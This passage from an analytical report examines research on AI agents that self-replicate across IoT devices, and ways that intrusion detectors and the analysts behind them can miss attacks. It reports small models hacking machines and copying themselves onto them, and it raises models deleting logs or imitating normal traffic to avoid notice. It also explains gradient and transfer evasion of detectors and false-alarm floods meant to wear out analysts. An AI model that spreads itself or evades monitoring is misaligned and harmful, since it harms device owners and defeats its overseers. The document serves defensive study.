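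A very large number of boxes wouldn't provide much computing power either. 华尔街见闻 reports that a botnet of two million devices, roughly the size of Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. But together, the devices would match only about 40 specialised AI chips, according to the Russian news article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Such a botnet would appeal to an attacker because nobody could switch it off in one place.

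The second test required Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to adapt the software that runs another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to different hardware. Such software has to suit the processor, the operating system and the available memory, and even experienced programmers can spend hours getting it to work on a new machine. Qwen read the error messages, installed missing software and got Llama running on eight of the nine types of hardware.

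Zhou and Freeman also let each copy leave notes for its successors about what had and hadn't worked. The success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The model didn't change, so the whole improvement came from the notes.

For the third test, the researchers set up eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall and asked models to find a device, get in, install a model and move on to the next. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four trials and seven in the fifth. Cybernews reports that it was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle.

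Getting into the devices was trivial, however, because they had a debugging port that required no password. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for this reason. They deliberately left out the break-in because earlier studies had already tested whether small models can exploit flaws. Some TV boxes do leave the factory with the port open, and Kimwolf's operators took advantage of this. But the test did not measure how GLM-5.2 would have performed against a locked device.

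No single test combined all of this. The model that ran on real TV boxes didn't attack anything. Qwen3.5-9B handled unfamiliar hardware but couldn't reliably complete the full cycle. GLM-5.2 completed the cycle, but on emulated devices with open ports. The results include the number of devices reached and models started, but no detection rate.

### Michael Bailey's objections

Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, expects self-replicating models to appear at some point. But he told Engadget that calling Anthropic's experiments self-replication is "somewhat of a misnomer". A worm puts a complete copy of itself on every machine, whereas each of the TV boxes held only a fragment of a model. He thinks a real AI botnet would resemble a dropper, which is malware that gets onto a device and installs other programs. Each device would receive a small program that took its instructions from elsewhere.

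The test with GLM-5.2 supports him. The model installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the eight devices, although news reports describe it as copying itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account of the study, GLM-5.2 is far too big for a TV box and ran on a separate server throughout. Even the smaller model might not fit on a real box. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as the boxes, and it took up 768 megabytes in compressed form. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 6 gigabytes.

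Bailey is right about the word, but the distinction matters less to the owner of a hijacked camera than to a researcher. A worm is dangerous because it reaches the next device without a person's help, and GLM-5.2 did that. Guan and colleagues' worm also worked much as Bailey describes. Its copies on small machines were only programs that queried a model elsewhere, and it still spread through most of the network. The distinction does matter for defence, because a device that can't run a model itself has to stay in contact with one that can, and defenders can look for that contact or cut it.

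In other tests, agents have fully copied themselves, but on much better hardware. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents broke into a web application, stole passwords and started a working copy of the model on the hacked machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, did this in 33% of its attempts, with a data-centre GPU to run on.

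Bailey's other main objection is that Anthropic didn't show "in a compelling way" that AI can take over the work of adapting malware to new devices. The full cycle ran only on an emulated network with a trivial exploit.

The best evidence that an AI agent can set up software on unfamiliar machines comes from a test on nine types of hardware. A small model succeeded on eight of them without help, whereas Mirai's developers had to do this kind of work by hand. But the hardware that 华尔街见闻 names is a Mac, a PC with a powerful graphics card and a small board made for AI projects. People already run language models on all of these, and there are plenty of guides to doing so. A thermostat with an undocumented chip would be a much harder test. The test also covered only installation, because the model didn't have to gain access to the machines itself. Guan and colleagues provide better evidence on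 gaining access, although their IoT devices were virtual machines.

Bailey also points out that some worms change their code and behaviour as they spread. He says an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same, which Anthropic didn't attempt. That requirement seems too strict, because an agent writes new commands for each device anyway, and the notes in Anthropic's study changed how the copies behaved without any retraining. Those notes made the copies better at installing software, but it isn't known whether notes could also make them harder to recognise.

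### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models (up to 30 billion parameters) will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. These models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The forecast would come true if a small model completed the same simplified test, even if no AI botnet existed by then. Zhou and Freeman think that small self-spreading models "may be possible soon after".

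Success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Those figures aren't specific to small models, and when the institute published them in December 2025, it still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Palisade Research's results are more directly relevant to small models. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the previous version that is more than four times as large. The larger model succeeded in only 6% to 19% of attempts.

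Other estimates are a little later. Canal told Engadget that he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried, but that Anthropic may know more than he does. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 6 to 12 months for a whole swarm of such replicators. Anthropic's warning could have been partly marketing, since the company filed to sell shares to the public soon after the study appeared, but Canal and Bailey, who don't work there, also expect self-replicating models.

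Two later developments are only indirectly relevant to the forecast. One is exploit_agent, the system in Google's November report. It carries out the break-in that Anthropic left out, but it attacks websites from an ordinary server.

The other is Saxton's home experiment, published ten days after the study. He gave the 1-billion-parameter model on his cheap computer three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It kept to the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. The model is far smaller than the 30 billion parameters in the forecast, so its mistake doesn't refute the forecast, but it does illustrate the gap between what a single cheap device can run today and what an attack would require. Until small models get much better, an attacker has to link many devices together, as Anthropic did, or keep the model somewhere else.

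### Would anyone have noticed?

A competent defender would probably have noticed the worm in the 33-machine test. It left obvious traces, and more than half of its attempts to take over a machine failed, often because it had sent faulty code. Failures can show up in logs and network traffic, so the repeated attempts that helped the worm spread would also have given a detector many chances to catch it.

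Anthropic's TV boxes would instead have stood out by exchanging data with each other. Boxes that share a model have to do this for every token they produce, and a TV box normally has no reason to keep communicating with 14 others. Their downloads of several gigabytes wouldn't have looked suspicious, because such devices stream films every evening. These are only guesses, since the teams didn't put a detector on the network and count its alerts.

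Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, made a similar criticism of Palisade Research's tests. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. His point is reasonable for companies, but most homes have no monitoring.

Guan and colleagues warn that the traces are a result of how they built their worm and that a future attacker could tell the model to avoid them, for example by deleting logs or imitating normal traffic. This is plausible, because a model that can plan a break-in can also plan to be careful. But agents may not adapt to a detector as well as they adapted to unfamiliar machines. In all three studies, the agents improved because they got feedback on everything they tried, such as an error message, a failed login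 or a program that didn't start. An IDS that silently alerts an analyst gives the attacker no such feedback. The agent would learn that something was wrong only when somebody blocked it, and by then it might have lost the device.

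## Why can a machine-learning detector miss an attack?

A trained detector relies on only a few measurements of the traffic, so an attacker may be able to predict what it will miss even without feedback from it. If the attacker changes the right measurements, the detector may class a working attack as harmless. Researchers call this an evasion attack and have demonstrated it many times on recorded IoT traffic, but much less often on a working network.

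### How a detector draws its boundary

Suppose a detector uses only two features of each flow, its duration and the number of packets sent in reply. Each flow is then a point on a two-dimensional chart. Training sets a boundary with most of the harmless flows on one side and most of the attacks on the other. The detector then classifies a new flow only by which side it falls on. Detectors with 13 or 30 features work the same way in 13 or 30 dimensions.

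The shape of the boundary depends on the type of model. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a flow lasted longer than a second, so its boundary consists of straight steps. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees. A neural network's boundary can be a smooth curve. An anomaly detector's boundary surrounds normal traffic. One common kind, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses traffic data and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar traffic well, so a large error suggests that the traffic is unusual.

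The boundary is only an estimate, because the training data contain a small sample of all possible traffic. *AdIoTack* (Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili) describes one way the estimate can be wrong. A decision tree trained only on normal traffic might recognise a camera by checking that it sends at least a certain number of packets, without checking for a maximum. A flood of thousands of packets would then pass as normal camera traffic.

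### Evasion as a constrained problem

Let x be the list of feature values for an attack flow, f the detector's verdict and δ the change that the attacker makes. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) = harmless, x + δ ∈ V and x + δ ∈ W

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, V contains every list of values that real traffic could produce, and W contains those with which the attack still works. Attackers prefer small changes because they take less effort and are less likely to spoil the attack. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) uses a closely related version, in which the attacker limits the size of the change to ε and looks for the most effective change within that limit.

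An invented detector with two features shows how this works. It calculates a score for each flow and raises an alert if the score is above zero:

score = 10 − 4 × duration in seconds − 1 × reply packets

An attack flow that lasts 0.5 seconds and receives two reply packets scores 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, so the detector flags it. The attacker can't make the other machine reply more often, but can keep the connection open longer. Each extra second lowers the score by 4, so the attacker needs 6 / 4 = 1.5 extra seconds. The flow still carries the same attack, but it now lasts two seconds and scores 10 − 8 − 2 = 0, which raises no alert.

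If the other machine instead closes every connection after one second, the lowest score the attacker can reach is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and evasion is impossible even though the detector hasn't changed. Even where evasion works, it slows the attack. If the attacker opens 1,000 such connections one after another, the disguise increases the total time from about eight minutes to 33.

Nobody can solve the problem by hand for a neural network with dozens of features, so researchers use the gradient, which tells them how much the model's error would grow if they raised each feature slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error:

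x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's error and ∇ₓJ is its gradient. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tried such methods on about 2,200 neural-network configurations. The attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose from 30 to 123, because they could spread small changes over more of them. This assumes that an attacker can change every feature, which is rarely true of network traffic.

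### Why traffic is harder to disguise than an image

Much of this research began with images. An attacker can alter each pixel of a photograph separately, and the result is always a valid image. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four conditions for altering real objects such as programs. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to an analyst, and the change must survive any automatic processing before the object reaches the model.

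For network traffic, the first two conditions rule out many combinations of feature values. Features depend on one another, so an attacker who adds a packet also changes the total number of bytes and the packets per second. Pashamokhtari and colleagues give the example of ten Ethernet frames, the units in which a local network carries data. Each frame is at least 64 bytes, so ten of them total at least 640 bytes. A detector will still classify a row of numbers with a lower total, even though no traffic could produce it.

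Other features, such as the number of replies, depend on the machine at the other end of the connection. An attacker also can't take back packets that a device has already sent, so if the detector counts packets by the minute, the attacker can only add to the current minute's total. And the traffic must follow its protocol, or the receiving machine may reject it.

Network traffic is in one respect easier to disguise than a photograph. An altered photograph usually has to look unchanged to a person, but nobody watches individual packets. Pashamokhtari and colleagues point out that an attacker can add traffic that would look irrelevant and random to a person, as long as the detector doesn't flag it. The added traffic has to look plausible only if an analyst investigates.

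### Altered tables and altered traffic

Researchers often test evasion by taking the feature values from a recorded attack, changing some of them and running the detector on the result. This is quick and shows how sensitive the model is to small changes. A stricter test alters the packets themselves and has the monitoring system recalculate the features.

The two tests can give very different results. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studied an earlier attack, PANDA, using traffic from real IoT devices. PANDA turns 235 packets into a grayscale image, changes only the part representing the time between packets, and converts the image back into packets. Its developers had reported that the altered traffic reliably got past an autoencoder and also fooled other detectors.

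In Bunzel and Siwakoti's tests, the disguise worked while the altered data were still in the computer's memory. When they saved the data as an ordinary packet file and read it back in, the detector's error returned almost to its level for the original attack. Saving undid much of the disguise because it rounded the gaps between packets to whole microseconds and forced each timestamp to come after the one before. A cruder attack with larger changes might survive being saved. But PANDA was designed to produce valid packets, so its failure is a good reason to distrust success rates from tables alone.

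Pashamokhtari and colleagues attacked a working network of nine consumer devices. Their detector was trained only on harmless traffic. Every minute, it counted the packets and bytes that each device sent and received, identified the device type from those counts, and raised an alert if its confidence was too low. The attack made devices send a flood of replies to a victim elsewhere. To disguise it, the researchers added a little traffic of other kinds so the totals for the minute matched a pattern that the model accepted. The added packets came to 2% of the attack packets for one type of flood and 14% for another.

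In the reported results for a switch, a Chromecast and a camera, the detector caught the undisguised attacks but missed the disguised ones, except during one minute when a network fault dropped some of the added packets.

This is much stronger evidence than an edited table, but the attacker had several advantages:

- The researchers gave it a complete copy of the detector.
- It controlled an infected machine on the same local network.
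- It knew when each one-minute count began. When its timing was half a minute out, its success rate against a motion sensor fell from 100% to 23%, though this made almost no difference with the Chromecast.

Even so, the attack was impossible on three of the nine devices. One camera had already sent more of a certain kind of traffic than any available disguise allowed, and the researchers couldn't properly redirect traffic for a light bulb and a smart speaker. The detector also had a false-alarm rate of 9%, so few operators would want it.

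Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi found in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) that changing the timing of traffic, without adding any, makes some attacks on industrial IoT networks harder to detect but barely affects the detection of others.

### What the attacker has to know

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* distinguishes attackers by how much they know. An attacker with full knowledge has the model, its settings and its training data, and can calculate gradients directly. This is generally unrealistic, but defenders can use it to gauge the worst case. An attacker with partial knowledge might know which features the detector uses. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model.

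One black-box method is to send many variants of an attack and observe the detector's verdicts. This works well against a website that labels uploaded photographs, because the site returns a label every time. An intrusion detection system doesn't show outsiders its verdicts, so the method is impractical against it, as elShehaby and Matrawy argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

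The other method needs no answers from the target. The attacker collects similar traffic, trains a substitute detector on it and looks for ways to disguise an attack that fool the substitute. Some of these will also fool the real detector, an effect called transfer, because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries between normal traffic and attacks. Transfer is never guaranteed, but it is probably easier on IoT networks than on office networks. An attacker can buy the same camera as the victim and record its normal traffic, but office traffic depends on how employees behave, which is harder to copy.

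### A test of transfer on IoT detectors

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with an attacker who can change only part of each flow. Of the 13 features describing a flow, the attacker can directly change three: its duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Five others, such as packets per second, depend on these three. The remaining five, including the protocol and the number of reply packets, stay fixed.

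The method calculates the average harmless flow and moves the attack flow a small step towards it. If the attacker's substitute detector still flags the flow, the method tries another combination of the three changeable features and then a larger step, up to ten steps in all. After each change, it corrects any value outside the permitted range. It needs no gradient and took less than two seconds per flow on average.

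Debicha and colleagues used two public datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, which contain normal traffic and staged attacks from a university laboratory in Canberra. They split each dataset equally between the defender and the attacker. Each side trained four types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and k-nearest neighbours (which compares a flow with the most similar ones in its training data). On unaltered traffic, all of them scored above 90% on the standard measures, including the detection rate.

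The disguised flows reduced the defender's detection rate to between 49% and 64% on average:

| Defender's model | Average over four substitutes | Against a random-forest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 50% |
| Random forest | 53% | 49% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 53% |

The random forest was the attacker's best substitute against all four models, including XGBoost, so the attacker didn't have to guess which type of model the defender used.

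Some attacks became far harder to detect than these averages suggest. XGBoost's detection rate for DDoS attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor attacks, the rate fell from over 90% to under 10% with every model. The changes were small, altering a flow's duration on ToN-IoT by an average of about 0.1 to 1 second, and many flows there crossed the boundary at the first step. Debicha and colleagues also built a filter for disguised flows, which recovered part of the lost detection.

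The restrictions make this study more realistic than most tests on tables of traffic data, but it is still a test of that kind. Debicha and colleagues explain how an attacker could produce the changes by delaying packets, adding some or padding their contents, but they don't report sending the altered traffic over a network. If an attacker sends an extra packet, the other machine may well answer it, which would change the number of replies that the study treats as fixed. The study also doesn't measure whether the disguised floods could still overwhelm a target.

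The attacker's training data may also have been unrealistically similar to the victim's, because both halves of each dataset came from the same laboratory, with the same devices and attack tools. A real attacker would have to imitate the victim's network, and the substitute would probably be less accurate.

A detector that misses most individual flows may still catch a hijacked device that sends many of them. If each of 20 flows had an independent 14% chance of detection, the probability of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. But a detector that misses one flow tends to miss others with the same disguise, so the real probability could be much lower.

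### Three types of detector on ACI-IoT-2023

Defenders might try to avoid the problem by choosing a better type of model. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared three types on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows that covers harmless traffic and 11 kinds of attack. The three were a random forest and two neural networks: an LSTM, which is designed for sequences, and what Raj and colleagues call a convolutional neural network (CNN).

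They altered the flows with FGSM and PGD. Since a random forest has no gradient, it received the flows that they had altered to fool the CNN. The table gives the share of flows that each detector classified correctly:

| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
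| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The random forest was the best detector before the attack, but its performance collapsed at the smallest change to the flows. Raj and colleagues attribute this to its step-shaped decision boundary, where a tiny change can push a flow over a threshold and alter the votes of many trees. They recommend CNNs for real networks.

The experiment does show that high accuracy on unaltered data doesn't guarantee robustness, since the detector that scored best on that data failed most abruptly. But the recommendation goes too far, because the altered flows don't correspond to real traffic. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that all of them would be broken packets.

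The choice of features is another problem. Raj and colleagues gave their detectors each flow's identifier and timestamp. Researchers recording a dataset run each attack at a particular time, so a model can learn the schedule instead of the attack. A random forest whose timestamp thresholds fell between two recording sessions would be very accurate on this dataset but very easy to mislead. Raj and colleagues don't test whether this happened. elShehaby and Matrawy removed identifiers and timestamps from their own data because a detector can't apply them to new traffic.

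The accuracy figures are also hard to translate into a number of missed attacks. A detector that mistakes one type of scan for another loses accuracy but still raises an alert. The researchers altered the harmless flows too, which a real attacker usually can't do, so some of the errors are false alarms.

The random forest may have detected even fewer attacks than its accuracy of 26.8% suggests. Harmless flows made up 26.9% of the test data, so a detector that called every flow harmless would get nearly the same score while missing every attack. The published totals don't prove that the forest did this, and Raj and colleagues report that it still recognised some password-guessing attacks.

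The detector called a CNN has no convolutional layers, which look for patterns in neighbouring values. It is an ordinary neural network with six fully connected layers, so the test results can't be used to judge CNNs. Other studies didn't find random forests especially weak. In the test by Debicha and colleagues, the forest did about as well as a decision tree, and Pashamokhtari and colleagues found a random forest harder to fool than two other tree-based models. None of the three detectors tested on ACI-IoT-2023 had any protection, such as adversarial training, in which developers add disguised attacks to the training data.

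### Attackers that learn from feedback

Soon after Brundage and colleagues published their 2018 forecast, researchers built programs that learn from a detector's outputs how to evade it, though these programs were specialised and couldn't plan a break-in. In one experiment that Ennaji and colleagues describe, the attacker targeted Kitsune, a detector made of several autoencoders. It used Kitsune's outputs to train a copy, worked out which features mattered most and altered packets accordingly. In another, the attacker received only the detector's decision to accept or reject each sample, but still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average against eight detectors.

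Other researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries changes and receives a reward when one works. Pashamokhtari and colleagues describe an IoT example that kept adding random noise to recorded attacks until the detector stopped flagging them. They object that the resulting numbers may not describe a real attack. Some teams trained one neural network to generate fake traffic and another to distinguish it from real traffic, improving the first by training it to fool the second. According to Debicha and colleagues, this can produce very convincing samples but takes a lot of data and computing power.

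All of these attackers need many attempts. When Ennaji and colleagues let a search program use a random forest's outputs, the program made between ten and about 329,000 queries, depending on the type of attack. On a real network, each query would be suspicious traffic that the defender could record.

Language-model agents could do much of the preparation that used to require a specialist, such as recording a device's normal traffic, training a substitute and writing the program that changes the timing of packets. The agents in VEXAIoT and in the worm built by Guan and colleagues already corrected some of their own failed attacks. An agent can also use information that a reinforcement-learning program can't, such as the manual of a security product that it finds on the network, although this doesn't give it access to the detector's verdicts.

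### Are these attacks realistic?

The datasets used to train and test detectors are a weakness. elShehaby and Matrawy used a corrected version of the popular CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset because the original had wrong labels and errors in its calculated features. A review cited in their 2023 paper found that some intrusion datasets were outdated and most were too similar to each other. In ACI-IoT-2023, one kind of attack is so rare that the test data contain only one example, and Raj and colleagues give conflicting counts for several other kinds. Debicha and colleagues trained their models on a balanced mix of harmless and malicious flows, whereas attacks are normally a small minority.

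It is hard to tell whether these flaws make the experiments overstate or understate the danger. A detector that relies on a quirk of the laboratory, such as an attack tool that always waits the same length of time, is easy to fool, so the experiments may overstate the danger. But harmless traffic is more varied on a real network. A detector there may have to accept a wider range of traffic as normal to avoid constant false alarms, which would make attacks easier to hide.

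Critics also doubt that attackers know enough about the victim's model. An outsider rarely has access to it, and it may soon change. In their 2023 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy found that regular retraining on recent data can make evasion less effective, because an attack disguised to evade the old model may not evade the retrained one.

A more basic objection is that criminals don't bother with such methods. elShehaby and Matrawy quote other researchers who looked for real cases and concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients." *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. In those cases, it isn't clear who would want to do the same in real life.

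This objection is convincing for most attacks on homes today. A household without an IDS has no detector for an attacker to evade, so Kimwolf's operators would have gained nothing by building a substitute detector.

It is a less convincing reason to trust detectors on better-protected networks, because attackers don't need gradients. Debicha and colleagues use only averages, and Pashamokhtari and colleagues search through the branches of decision trees. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, which takes more trial and error but no mathematics. Pashamokhtari and colleagues also cite a McAfee report of malware that got past machine-learning security products in 2018, although malware detectors usually examine files rather than traffic.

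As with AI-run attacks, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Even if investigators find the intrusion without an alert, they may see only that a device sent its packets slightly more slowly than expected, with no sign that the attacker calculated the delay.

Blind changes, in which the attacker alters the traffic without any model of the detector, are among the methods that elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical. The results are inconsistent, which would be a serious drawback for a spy who has to get into one particular company but matters much less to someone building a botnet. If a random delay fooled the detector on only one network in five (an invented figure), the botnet's operator could use the devices on that network and abandon the other four.

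## Why can human operators miss an attack?

Even when a detector flags an attack, somebody has to pick out that alert and recognise what it means. Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary traffic that even a very good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Attackers can make this worse by setting off false alarms on purpose. They can also make a hijacked device or a malicious program look normal to the people who check it.

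### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Stefan Axelsson described the basic problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

Suppose an IoT network carries one million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of malicious flows and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so only about one alert in eleven would be real.

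The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of flows that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With p fixed at 100 in a million, different detectors give these results:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
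| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 14% | 0.1% | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |

Harmless flows far outnumber attacks and cause the false alarms, so catching every attack would hardly help the analyst. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would help a great deal. Debicha and colleagues reduced one model's detection rate to 14% by disguising DDoS flows. This removes most of the real alerts but none of the false ones, so the remaining real alerts are harder to find.

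Axelsson gave the example of a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested a detector with a 9% false-alarm rate. At that rate, checking nine household devices every minute would cause nearly 1,200 false alarms a day.

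The calculation understates how easily an analyst could notice a noisy attack, because it treats each flow as a separate alert. If the software groups alerts by device and all 99 flagged flows came from one camera, the analyst might see a single case that stands out from false alarms scattered across the network.

### Alert fatigue

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a nine-person security operations centre at a US supercomputing facility. Its network monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were related to successful attacks. At least 27% concerned failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where legitimate activity correctly matched a detection rule. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alerts, because they aren't detection errors.

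The facility's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a factory or an office would probably have a different mix. The centre also blocks some suspicious addresses automatically, which reduces its analysts' workload. Even so, network alerts couldn't reveal four of the 11 successful attacks during the study period.

Analysts in a user study in *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 10 minutes each, the 1,099 alerts in the example above would keep 23 people busy for an eight-hour shift.

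Many alerts therefore get no investigation at all, though estimates of the share vary widely:

- 28%, according to a survey of 250 professionals reported in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026)
- nearly half, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026)
- 67%, according to a 2023 vendor report quoted in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026)

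All three figures come from security vendors or from work that a vendor sponsored, and vendors benefit if the problem looks large.

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention and judgement under this load. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures it by false alarms, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. It cites only analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports as evidence of that drop. The effect also occurs outside security. Between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, according to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*. Axelsson cited research in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

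Analysts also learn to ignore types of alert that local activity usually explains. This is a sensible way to save time, but the habit tends to persist once somebody writes it into the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in particular circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one covering a method of attack.

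Attackers can easily abuse some exclusions. Of those that depend on a file's name or location, 64.1% would also cover a malicious program that had the right name. The rules concern computer logs, not IoT traffic, but an analyst could similarly miss an attack on a camera after silencing all its alerts because it routinely triggers them.

Analysts can also dismiss an alert correctly without knowing why it was harmless. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed six real cases to 12 analysts at one European security operations centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The sample is small, and job experience may make up for a poor explanation. But an analyst who dismisses an alert for the wrong reason is more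 likely to dismiss a similar one caused by an attacker.

IoT devices get less attention than computers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 security staff, in which 16% said their security operations centre covered all its at-risk smart systems and 29% said it covered some. The most common triggers for a response were alerts from protective software on computers (86%), automated alerts from central log systems (78%) and reports from users (77%). A hijacked camera will rarely set off protective software or prompt a user to report it.

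### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can deliberately add to this load. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) made harmless traffic look malicious, the reverse of the usual evasion attack. (FPR means false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate.) They assumed that the attacker already controlled one device on an industrial network, such as a temperature sensor, but knew nothing about the detector's internal workings. They altered the device's ordinary messages in a way that did no damage, and a real server accepted the altered messages.

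Four published detectors correctly classified every unaltered message of this type. When the messages were altered, one detector wrongly flagged 80.19% of them as attacks, and the other three flagged 100%. Three of the four detectors were more than 90% confident in most of their mistakes, so an analyst who checked only high-confidence alerts would still see false alarms. Retraining removes most of this weakness but makes the detectors worse at recognising some real attacks.

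The test has limits. Two ordinary computers stood in for the sensor and the server, and all four detectors were trained on the same public dataset. Ahsan and Liu tested only unencrypted messages, and encryption would change the features the detectors rely on.

The researchers then simulated the effect of the false alarms on a team that takes 30 seconds per alert and receives 115 to 119 alerts an hour, just below its limit of 120. With the false alarms, the waiting time for genuine alerts rose from 56.37 to 154.32 seconds over an hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. The daily increase of 1.92 hours agrees with the "up to 2 hr" in the study's abstract but not with the "several hours" in its introduction.

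It isn't clear whether these hours are a total or an average. They are cumulative in the description of the method, meaning the waiting times of all genuine alerts added together, but an average in the results. An average wait of more than nine hours isn't plausible, because the standard formula for such a queue gives less than half an hour even at 119 alerts an hour. If the hours are a total, the increase is only two or three seconds per alert. But as totals they are far lower than the formula predicts, so the units may be wrong. The simulation is reasonable evidence that false alarms delay genuine investigations, but not that any one investigation would start two hours late.

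The delay could be much longer if the false alarms pushed the team past its limit. Suppose the team normally receives 115 alerts an hour and an attacker adds 20. The backlog then grows by 15 an hour, and after a day the team is 360 alerts behind, which is three hours of work.

How many alerts an attacker can add depends on how the software groups them. Ahsan and Liu consider a site with 50,000 devices that each send one message a second. If 1% of the devices sent altered messages and every flagged message raised its own alert, the team would receive about 400 alerts a second. If the software combined each device's alerts into one case, the team would have 500 cases, which would still take it more than four hours to handle.

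None of this requires AI, and the idea of wearing out the guards is old. Axelsson cites a 1948 work that advises intruders to tackle an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. *RADAMS* (2021) proposed a way to manage operators' attention during "informational denial-of-service" attacks. AI could make such an attack easier without changing the deception, for example by letting an agent produce suitable messages for many types of device.

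An attentive operator could still notice that the alarms come from devices that used to be quiet. A sensor that suddenly starts sending unusual messages may be under someone else's control, so it is worth investigating even if the messages do nothing. But because each message is harmless, an operator could easily close the cases as false alarms.

### False readings on the screen

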